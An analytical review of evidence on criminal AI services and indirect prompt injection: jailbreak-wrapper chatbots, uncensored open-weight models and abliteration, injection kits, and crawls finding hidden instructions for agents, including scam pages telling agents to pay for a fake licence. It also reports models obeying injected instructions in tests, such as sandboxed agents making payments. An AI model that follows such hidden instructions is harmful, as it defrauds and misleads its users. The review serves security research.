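Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The original evidence comes from *Notes from Underground*, by researchers at Proofpoint, which sells email security. They found sellers on closed forums advertising subscriptions to such tools from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for any agent that reads them. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because an assistant may summarise one before the user has accepted or even opened it.

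The researchers reproduce output from the advertised tools, which shows that somebody built them, but they don't show an agent obeying any of it. They call it debatable whether an agent would process the hidden text in one PDF as the seller intended. They describe the methods as experimental and say they have yet to see criminals use hidden text regularly or on a large scale. Their explanation is that tricking people still works very well, so criminals have little incentive to change.

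Proofpoint reports asking prices for injection kits but no buyer, review or payment, and none of the other companies or academics documents a completed sale. There is evidence that a few people were trying to sell such kits in 2026, but not yet enough to call this a market.

There is some indirect evidence of shared tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several web domains, and thought this suggested organised tooling. The people responsible might have bought a kit, or they might have copied a free example, as people have done with jailbreaks since 2023. Neither Forcepoint nor Google, which ran its own scan, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

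Surveys of what criminals sell don't mention injection kits. Kaiser sorted the offers into four categories: altered or purpose-built models, tools for identity fraud, AI-assisted malware and infrastructure, and jailbroken or stolen AI services. The last category made up most of the offers, with prices starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Rapid7, another security company, lists jailbreak wrappers, Telegram bots, prompt packs, open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked keys. ReliaQuest explains this emphasis on access by saying that effective offensive tools are expensive to build and still unreliable.

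It isn't obvious what a buyer would get for $150 a month, since hiding text in an email takes almost no skill. A subscription would be worth the money if the seller kept finding instructions that worked on particular agents and replaced them whenever the agents' makers changed something. Such a service would resemble the trade in short-lived jailbreaks, but Proofpoint does not report that anyone provides it.

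### Why the accounts differ

The best argument for taking the companies seriously is that researchers may not have access to private sales of exploits. Someone who can hijack a widely used agent gains more by selling the method to a few trusted buyers than by posting it where the agent's maker might see it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if people had found something useful, guides, adaptations and second-hand tools would normally have reached the open forums by now. This is convincing for mass-market products such as chatbots, but less so for an exploit that loses its value when too many people know about it.

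The Cambridge update also covered too few threads to rule out a small trade. If 100 of the 175,290 threads were adverts for injection kits, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. The threads picked by the language model might have included a few, but it was used to find something else. The finding is stronger for the years up to 2025 because the researchers read much more from that period, though far fewer businesses had agents worth attacking then.

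The academics have an advantage over keyword searches because they know what the posts were about. From mid-2025, Hughes and colleagues saw a sharp rise in threads by people who feared losing their programming jobs to AI. Members were also posting chatbot-written explanations of basic security to build their reputations, and some forums had installed chatbots that expanded on news bulletins. A keyword search can count all of these posts as criminal interest in AI.

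A post on a criminal forum may not be about crime, and its writer may not be a criminal. In *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the opening posts in a leaked forum database from 2015 and 2016. Only a quarter of these posts were explicitly about crime, and over two-thirds of the people who wrote them never wrote one that was explicitly criminal. The data is old and the forum may not be typical. But Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* also refers to "cybercrime-adjacent users" alongside criminals, so the company evidently doesn't regard everyone it monitors as a criminal.

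Counting posts is useful because a company that searches every post each day can notice a new subject long before an academic team can sample posts, read them and write a paper. Ian Gray, Flashpoint's vice president of intelligence, told Help Net Security that the current discussion resembles the early stages of other criminal services that later grew large. He may be right, but many widely discussed ideas never become businesses, and many forum users have failed to make money from theirs.

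The companies' commercial interest in growth doesn't mean they invent the figures, and the researchers' claims are often more cautious than the headlines. Gray said that widespread operational use had not yet arrived. Sophos reports that only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to their tools for deception. Dupont and colleagues also reached sceptical conclusions, although they had a commercial partner.

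The Cambridge team also has a stake in its findings, because they support the theory that the criminal underground rarely produces anything technically new. That theory comes partly from earlier work by Collier, who co-wrote the study.

Forum talk can also understate use. In the Cambridge archive, the best-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, always featured in fewer than 25 threads at a time. Yet a breach in 2026 exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 of its users, according to Pogorelec. Some of these users were probably curious teenagers or security researchers, and several products have used the WormGPT name. Even so, if an injection kit ever sells well, a leaked customer list may be the first solid evidence of it.

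## Criminal AI services that researchers bought or took apart

A forum advert is poor evidence of what a buyer gets, so several research teams have bought criminal AI services, read their code or got them to reveal their hidden instructions. They found that the services mostly ran on a well-known company's model or one that anyone can download.

### How the business works

The seller first needs a model. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, lists three kinds that criminals use: models without safeguards, models supposedly designed for crime, and jailbroken mainstream models. Few could train a new model, since that takes expertise, data and a lot of computing power. Sellers usually rent one through a provider's API or download an open-weight one.

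A seller who rents access to a provider's model has to get around its refusals, so he writes a jailbreak. The customer types into the seller's branded chat window, and the seller's server adds the hidden jailbreak to every message, forwards the combined text to the provider and returns the answer. A seller who downloads a model can choose one whose refusals someone has already removed, and then he mainly needs a computer to run it on.

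The remaining work is ordinary selling. The seller puts up a page that takes cryptocurrency, advertises on forums and Telegram, and perhaps lets buyers try a few messages for free.

### Fourteen services from 2023

The most thorough examination of these services is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), though the products date from 2023. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, used GPT-4 to pick out the relevant ones and checked its choices by hand. This left them with 25 adverts for 14 services.

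The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and paid only if the seller refused. They got two products free and bought seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing, although their websites promised access by email as soon as the payment cleared. Another seller grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well his product worked, and wouldn't sell to them.

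The study also covers 198 free "projects" on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can publish a chatbot by adding a prompt to a model the site supplies. Keyword searches produced 749 candidates, and a text classifier flagged 571 as suspicious. The researchers then asked each flagged project for malware, phishing emails and fake websites, making each request three times, and kept any project that gave at least one usable answer.

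That standard was easy to meet. The classifier was a tool for spotting "not safe for work" text, and FlowGPT hosted a lot of erotic role-play, so some creators may never have had crime in mind. The figure of 198 is a better count of the chatbots that would have helped a criminal than of those made by criminals. The FlowGPT projects averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary projects, but the site's counter doesn't show what people used them for.

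### Finding the model underneath

Some services came as source code that named the model. For others, the researchers read the hosting page or watched the traffic between the chat window and the seller's server. Three services still left room for doubt, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a model by its answers. They put 20 requests to six candidate models, six times at each of 21 settings for randomness:

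20 requests × 6 models × 6 repeats × 21 settings = 15,120 queries, of which 6 failed.

The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87. It could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have named one of them even if a service ran on a different model. Its answers in these three cases are fairly convincing because they matched the traffic and the sellers' descriptions.

Across the services and projects, the researchers identified eight models. Six of the seven services whose model they could name ran on OpenAI models, three on GPT-3.5 and three on the older Davinci models. The Davinci models had so few safeguards that at least two sellers added no hidden instruction. Only one service, FreedomGPT, used an open-weight model. The other two products the researchers obtained, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts.

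The researchers also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Three were in the services' code, and creators had left another 127 visible on their project pages. The researchers got the other 52 by prompt injection, telling the chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions. The same technique had worked on 93% of the projects whose prompts were already visible.

EscapeGPT cost $64.98 a month, and its hidden prompt closely resembled one that anybody could copy from JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on prompts.

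### How well the products worked

The researchers tested the nine products on requests taken from the sellers' adverts, repeating each three times. To pass, an answer had to have the right format and get past a standard detection service. Code also had to compile, emails had to read easily, and web pages had to display.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that passed | Emails that passed | Websites that passed |
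|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

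Neither price nor the underlying model indicated how good a service was. EscapeGPT and XXXGPT both ran on GPT-3.5 but ranked at opposite ends of the table for code. The sellers' hidden prompts probably explain much of that difference.

Passing these checks doesn't mean an attack would succeed. Two security professionals looked through 60 programs and websites that had passed and found seven harmless. In a harder test, the services produced 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. Only 22 compiled, and none worked against that software. Many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of the programs did work against a deliberately vulnerable training platform, so some services could produce a generic attack but couldn't adapt it to a real target.

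The phishing was also mediocre. The 83 people surveyed recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were generally suspicious, and mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. The survey also hid sender addresses and web addresses, which people normally rely on. Models have improved so much since 2023 that a service built on a current one would presumably do far better on all these tests.

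The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had used such output in a crime. Nobody had previously submitted the generated malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and none of 71 real phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely matched the generated ones. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a model's output seldom repeats exactly and 71 emails is a tiny sample.

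### What WormGPT earned

Monthly subscriptions to the 2023 services cost up to $199. For comparison, the researchers found a conventional computer worm on sale for $399.

Revenue is much harder to find than prices. The researchers identified one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that belonged to WormGPT, and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They put the total at $28,325, which is hard to reconcile with their own data. They value 0.241 bitcoin at $26,783, which implies about $111,000 per bitcoin, when the price was then between roughly $25,000 and $30,000. They also value 2.41 ether at $1,542, or about $640 each, when ether was trading above $1,500.

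Those coins were worth about $11,000 at the time, or around $130 per payment. That is close to WormGPT's monthly price of €109, so the lower figure seems more plausible. Some of this money probably came from people who, like the researchers, paid and got nothing.

### Models without refusals

A seller who doesn't want to depend on OpenAI or its competitors can download a model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for suitable models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models. It hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one after another would have taken at least 13 years.

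The researchers instead looked at how models were related to each other and to training datasets. A model's page often names the model it derives from and the data its maker trained it on. A model probably has no safeguards if it derives from one without them and was trained on harmful answers. The team linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a network. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safeguarded, then trained a program to classify the others from their descriptions and their links in the network. In cross-validation, the program classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74% for searching the descriptions for telltale words.

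The program flagged 11,598 models as uncensored. In a check, 84 of them answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 safeguarded models.

The total is less alarming than it sounds. Most of the 17,104 models came from searches for words such as "uncensored", so the result can't be read as a share of all open-weight models. About three quarters of the flagged models were compressed versions of others, made to run on cheaper computers. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model that its maker released without safeguards, so its 20 million downloads are a poor measure of criminal use.

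However, removing a model's refusals has become easy. Makers of 548 of the models used "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals and deletes it without retraining. Ready-made scripts for this are publicly available.

The researchers also searched three underground forums for the models' names, which produced 16,106 listings. They filtered these by keyword and read what remained, which left 32 relevant listings, about one in 500, that named 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted services, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a free substitute for products like WormGPT.

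This is a very small number next to 11,598 models. Criminals may use only a few of them, and most of the demand may come from elsewhere. Of 52 commercial websites that the team confirmed were running uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. But a search for model names also misses sellers who conceal what their products run on, as sellers in this business commonly do.

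### Kriminal, Luciferus and Trim's tool

ReliaQuest reports that criminals in 2026 increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight models, which are less capable than the best hosted ones but more predictable and private. Recent investigations only partly support this, because sellers still rent hosted models.

The best-documented example is Kriminal, a chatbot on the ordinary web that its makers advertise as having no filters. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it is a jailbreak on top of other companies' models, although its makers deny this. The code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser names its suppliers and links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. It lists xAI's Grok as the main model, with Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialist tasks. Kriminal also offers Claude, but the code doesn't show how the operators get access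 to it.

ThreatDown's researchers then asked the chatbot to drop its persona, and it identified itself as Grok 4, but the code contains references to versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown rightly relies on the code and treats the chatbot's answer as only suggestive.

Kriminal subscriptions cost from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Its homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If these figures are accurate, the average user had sent eight messages. At the listed price of ten cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840, although subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market, but even if that is true, it may not be a large business. ThreatDown is the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI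 tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), and it sells protection to companies worried about such tools.

Luciferus may be an example of the open-weight approach. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* reports that a seller advertised the service on the Exploit forum in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. He claimed to have his own model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The Sophos researchers couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that he had built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. According to Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, they made a single test request, for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. The cheapest version of Luciferus supplied the code, but the researchers did not run it, so the test doesn't show whether the code works.

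The price is also uncertain. The forum advert lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's website lists subscriptions with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus, saying that he wanted to earn the forum's trust. A hundred days later he came back with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses. By his account, it uses fourteen conventional scanners, Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious findings, and the open-weight GLM-5 to write the reports.

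Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security, and his evidence is what Trim wrote on the forum. He doesn't report buying the tool or inspecting its code. He describes it as commercially deployed, but Trim was offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for partners who could help him make money. The conventional scanners, which don't need a jailbreak, may also perform many of the tool's functions.

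Trim says he adapted Claude Fable 5's leaked system prompt for Opus 4.8. Maor regards this as a significant escalation, but it seems less important than that, because a model's refusals also come from its training, which another model's instructions can't undo.

Outsiders do not yet know how some other services work. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a $300-a-month service whose developer claims to use his own models on his own servers and makes privacy promises that nobody outside can check. According to Red Sky Alliance, the security company Trellix could not tell whether a DarkGPT promoted on Russian-language Telegram channels in 2026 was an altered local model or a wrapper around another service.

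### Fraud and the apparent size of the market

Counting adverts or product names overstates the size of this market. In March 2024, the Malla researchers found that 24 of the 25 adverts in their study were still up, but only four of the nine products they had obtained still worked. A count of adverts that month would have included several products that no longer worked, as well as WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose sellers had taken the researchers' money and delivered nothing.

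Well-known names also outlast the products behind them, so adverts for "WormGPT" from 2023, 2025 and 2026 may come from three unrelated businesses. The developer of the original WormGPT announced its closure in 2023, blaming press attention. Cato's researchers found that a tool posted on BreachForums in February 2025 was Grok with a hidden instruction, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. SC Media says that such tools were offered under the names WormGPT and FraudGPT for up to $5,000. FraudGPT has likewise moved from standalone models to wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones, according to Rapid7.

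A leak in February 2026 exposed about 19,000 user records, the largest customer figure reported for these services. SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal forums, traces the leak to a website that used the WormGPT name but had no verifiable connection to the original developer, although it is widely described as a breach of WormGPT itself. SOCRadar thinks such sites are either jailbroken wrappers or scams that take payment and provide no service.

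A forum user alleged the leak. The site's operators haven't confirmed it, but the sample the user posted looked consistent with real user records, according to Zimmermann in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*. If the records are genuine, thousands of people signed up for a site called WormGPT. The records don't show how many paid, how many got a working product or whether any of them later committed a crime.

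Customers cheated by a fake service are unlikely to go to the police, because they were trying to buy help with fraud. They can complain on a forum, as several WormGPT customers did, but the seller can open another account under a new name. Fake services therefore make the number of real ones look larger than it is, and the money their victims lose still counts as market revenue.

### Evidence of actual use

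Researchers learn little about customers or harm from test purchases, and some of the best evidence of actual use comes from criminals' mistakes. AI coding tools save users' prompts on their computers, and Cisco Talos has collected many such records from malicious users. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found AI chats on seven unprotected servers linked to affiliates (people who carry out attacks with a group's software) of two ransomware groups. The servers also held stolen credentials and 46 builds of the program that encrypts victims' files.

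This evidence links AI use to people who were apparently attacking real victims, which a test purchase cannot do. It covers only careless criminals, who may not be typical.

### Why a service can outlive its jailbreak

When a provider blocks a jailbreak prompt, the seller can write or copy another and paste it into his server. His customers keep the same login and chat window. They may not notice the change, or they may see refusals for a day.

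Someone who jailbreaks a model himself may need a new method every week, while a seller can find each method once and use it for all his customers. With 100 customers paying $12.99 a month, he takes in $1,299 a month, some of which can go towards finding or buying the next jailbreak. He still has to spend time and money getting around safeguards, but each customer bears only a small part of that burden.

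The seller can also replace the model. Kriminal's code lists several models, and Trim's guide recommended alternatives for requests that Claude refused. If Luciferus does run on an open-weight model, it has no hidden jailbreak for a provider to block.

Some sellers don't or can't repair a service when it breaks. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired the Davinci models for ordinary commercial reasons, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working. Two months later, none of them had returned on another model. These cheap products depended on a particular model answering without a jailbreak, and their sellers may have decided that rebuilding them wasn't worth the effort.

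Kriminal would be harder to shut down in this way because its operators spread the work among several suppliers. The payment company sees only a cryptocurrency transfer and the hosting company sees only web traffic, so neither has much reason to suspect a crime. xAI has more reason to, because every message Kriminal sends to Grok includes the same hidden instruction. If xAI closed the account, the operators would need a new account and a new prompt.

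## Hidden instructions for agents found on the open web

Criminal AI services mostly help people misuse a model they already have access to. To hijack somebody else's agent, an attacker has to put instructions where the agent will read them. If he puts them on a public web page, researchers can find them too, and they have found thousands of such pages. Most seem to come from website owners who dislike automated readers, want publicity or are joking. A few clearly belonged to scams, but no report identifies anyone who lost money because an agent followed the instructions.

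### The largest crawl

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites or servers). They collected phrases that people use to override a model's instructions, expanded the list to 3,963 by swapping in synonyms, and searched every page for them. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which can find servers that no web page links to.

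These searches produced 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials, news stories and sample code about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches, labelled the groups and read the unresolved cases one by one. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches were genuine.

Common Crawl is the best guide to how widespread these instructions are, because the other two searches returned only machines that matched a phrase. It contained 9,676 affected pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The difference between the two counts matters because an operator can put instructions on thousands of pages by adding one line to his site's standard layout.

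About 81% of the Common Crawl instances came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material supplied by outsiders, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. An attacker who wants to reach agents through a website he doesn't own would normally have to use one of the last two routes. He could also break into the site, but the researchers would probably have attributed his text to the operator.

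Around 70% of the 15,387 instances were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Half were in headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. Others were in comments in the page's code or in data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 instances were visible to a human. The pages' styling hid 2,703, and most of the others had disappeared.

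A hidden instruction isn't good evidence of bad intent. Headers are invisible whatever they contain, and a site owner with a message for scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) has no reason to show it to human visitors.

### Protest, promotion and attack

The researchers grouped the instructions by meaning and labelled each group with one or more aims, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

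| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing text or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an automated visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which makes more than half of the instances look hostile, but the host counts suggest a milder reading. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both disruptive and protective instructions (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617). Many of the hosts' operators were apparently trying to keep scrapers away by making them produce rubbish, which is hostile to whoever runs the scraper but isn't fraud or theft.

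The promotional instructions are closer to ordinary web spam. They are meant to make an AI system recommend a product, cite a page as the best source or write only a favourable review, and 48 of them promote a job candidate. Some are plainly dishonest, though few would lead to a police investigation.

The instructions that most resemble attacks on an agent make up about 1.1% of the total. Thirteen try to obtain secrets or hidden instructions, and another 157, on 24 hosts, tell the system to run commands, such as deleting files or databases. Some are probably jokes, since one request for private data also asks for a comic poem. But they mainly target customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records, so one success could do more harm than thousands of spoiled summaries.

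Hidden instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than further down the rankings. Job boards, shops and web hosts had relatively high rates even among popular sites, probably because people who use them have something to gain from influencing a machine.

### How long the instructions stayed up

To date the instructions, the researchers checked earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an instruction three months before October 2025, 77% six months before, and 66% a year before.

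These percentages overstate how long a typical instruction lasts. The sample includes only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out those removed earlier, such as a scam page that was up for two weeks in the summer.

The January 2026 visit instead checked how many instances had since disappeared, and its results suggest a faster turnover. Of the 4,608 instances in ordinary page elements, 1,583 (34%) had gone after about three months. Job adverts had expired and owners had changed their pages. A few sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, although the researchers reloaded the pages in a normal browser to check. The visit didn't cover headers, which people probably change less often.

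Like the figures for the 2023 jailbreak prompts, these measure how long the text stayed online, not whether or how long it worked.

### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the instructions, each with different wording, on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page in four formats:

100 instructions × 4 formats × 13 models = 5,200 trials.

They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the hidden instruction. It had done so in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

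| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate, 8%, was for the smallest models reading plain text. The format matters because source code contains clues that a passage is a comment or is hidden by the page's styling. Plain text lacks those clues, so the passage looks like any other paragraph. Part of the difference arises because some trials failed when the source code was too long for some models, but even without those trials, the rate for source code is only about 1.4%.

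*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small experiment with a fake council page about bin collections, published with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. Text extraction dropped the two in a code comment and an image description. It passed on the other four as ordinary text, which disguised the hidden ones among them. If the extractor in the larger study behaved the same way, some of its plain-text trials contained no instruction, and the 3.9% understates the risk from the instructions that got through.

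The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, flagged the hidden instruction in a quarter of the attempts, far more often than the smallest models did. But in six trials, a model flagged the instruction and followed it anyway.

The 1.6% is a poor estimate of how often agents get hijacked. The test used a single task and models without tools, so it can't show whether an agent would pay someone or delete a file. The instructions were also mostly crude, and experts who tailor an attack to a particular agent succeed far more often.

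The user's request can matter as much as the model. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) planted test instructions in headers that three Claude models read while working as coding agents. By default, the models noticed the instructions and didn't act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs is very few, but a user who tells an agent to do whatever a website asks removes most of its protection against hidden instructions.

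### Whether the number is rising

Google has searched several editions of Common Crawl in a similar way. It looked for stock phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to deter agents. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude, and Google attributed them largely to individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

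Google also reported that instances in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, which may be small. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the nearest equivalents, command-running and data theft, came to at most 170 instances. A 32% rise from 170 would be 54 more, which one person could add by editing the shared layout of a small blog. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for that.

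More recent searches have found few attacks. Andrews, who works for the agent-security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from September 2026. She found 7,959 sites sending headers meant for AI systems, nearly all of which pointed to a file or service that an agent could use. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A week later, her company reported two injection attempts on 113,457 sites that publish guidance files for AI systems. These results are more convincing because Signals Corps would benefit from finding a bigger threat. They don't contradict Google's 32% figure, since they cover different parts of a website and don't measure change over time.

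### Scams that target agents

Security companies are the best sources on individual pages, which broad crawls cover in little detail. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a dozen cases and 22 techniques for building and hiding instructions. Its best-known case, which the team first reported in December 2025, is a page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

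This is good evidence of a criminal aim, because the page was a scam whether or not an AI system ever read it. Unit 42 calls it the first reported case of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed AI ad reviewer, so the scammer's 24 attempts may all have failed.

Another page impersonated a popular betting site and included instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. Several of the remaining cases look much less like crime. A blogger tried to waste a scraper's time, and the owner of a personal website wanted hiring software to rate him highly. A third page has instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, which would be theft if it worked, but the demand is so blunt that it may be a joke.

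Unit 42 has little information on which instructions work, so it grades these cases by the action requested. It gives its highest grade, "critical", to a copyright notice at the bottom of someone's personal page because the notice includes a request for an AI system to provide a company's contact details. The grades are useful for deciding what an agent should never be able to do, but they are a poor guide to how much danger a particular page poses.

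Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published around the beginning of July 2026, describes the clearest attempt to take money from agents. Zscaler, another security company, found a website posing as the documentation for a programming library. Its owner had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error might find it. In hidden text, the owner told the agent that it could fix the error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key.

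Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 models, in a sandbox with no real money at risk. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the sandbox test shows only that the method can work.

The scheme would need a lot of traffic to earn much. If 4 in 26 visiting agents paid $3 each, 1,000 visits would bring in about $460, and most agents can't spend money without asking. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggested that the small sums may be deliberate, because they could avoid triggering fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. That is plausible, though a low price also attracts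 human buyers.

The website's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for. Zscaler thinks the owner may have used the address in earlier attacks. Even a payment of the exact amount wouldn't prove that an agent had been fooled, because the page also showed the offer to human programmers.

Zscaler's second case was a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it above the real site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given the fake and other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. An agent that searches for the official site first would be much harder to fool, unless the scammer had also pushed that site out of the search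 results.

The scam advert, the betting site, the false licence and the copy of DeBank all have a fairly clear criminal aim, but none has a known victim. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, says that Zscaler's two cases caused financial losses, but Zscaler reports none.

### Whether shared wording points to a trade

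Khodayari and colleagues also measured how much of the text was copied. They removed variable details such as numbers and grouped instructions that shared most of their important words. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all instances.

Most of the repetition here has simpler explanations than the organised tooling Forcepoint suspected when it saw repetition of this kind. Four of the ten templates found on the most pages appeared on only one host each, so in each case a single website was repeating the same text. Together, these four accounted for 2,811 instances. Another template was on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study, and almost always appeared once per host. Nearly the same number of hosts sent one type of custom header, so the text may be a setting that people copied with some server software, or the work of one person with many servers.

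A criminal would be least likely to buy the templates that spread most widely. The template found on 1,018 hosts and the one that appeared most often overall, on 373 hosts, are both meant to make an AI system produce useless output. People share such templates for free, as they did with jailbreak prompts. By contrast, the template instructing AI systems to cite it as the authority on its subject appeared 541 times, all on one host.

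AI coding tools could also make unrelated scams look alike. According to SC Media, the code on the fake documentation site had the long explanatory comments typical of AI-generated programs. Two scammers who asked the same chatbot for the same kind of page might get very similar results without knowing of each other.

There is better evidence that some of the scam sites have a common owner. Zscaler traced the false licence to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with ten repositories that each linked to a similar site. This suggests that one person or group ran all ten sites, which needn't have involved any buying or selling. One of the ten, a shop selling running shoes, is also among Unit 42's cases. The $5,000 demand also appears in two catalogues, because OffSeq, a threat-information service, includes a website connected to it in a list drawn from Forcepoint's findings. Adding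 up the companies' cases would therefore count some operations twice.

Khodayari and colleagues say their data doesn't show coordination, though they see prompt injection becoming routine. A more direct test for a trade in injections would be to compare the texts from these crawls with the output of the injection kits that Proofpoint saw advertised on closed forums. If the same unusual wording appeared on scam sites with different owners, a sale would be a much better explanation than it is now.

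### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases associated with overriding a model's task, so they were bound to find mostly instructions that try to do this. They report that 99% of the instructions do, and suggest that defenders look for such attempts first. The false licence instead presented a payment as a routine way to fix an error. A page like that might not contain any of the 3,963 phrases.

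The researchers acknowledge that they would also miss disguised wording, other languages, text inside images and pages behind a login. The page selling military glasses assembled some of its hidden text only after a browser opened it, so a crawler that saves only the original source would miss that text.

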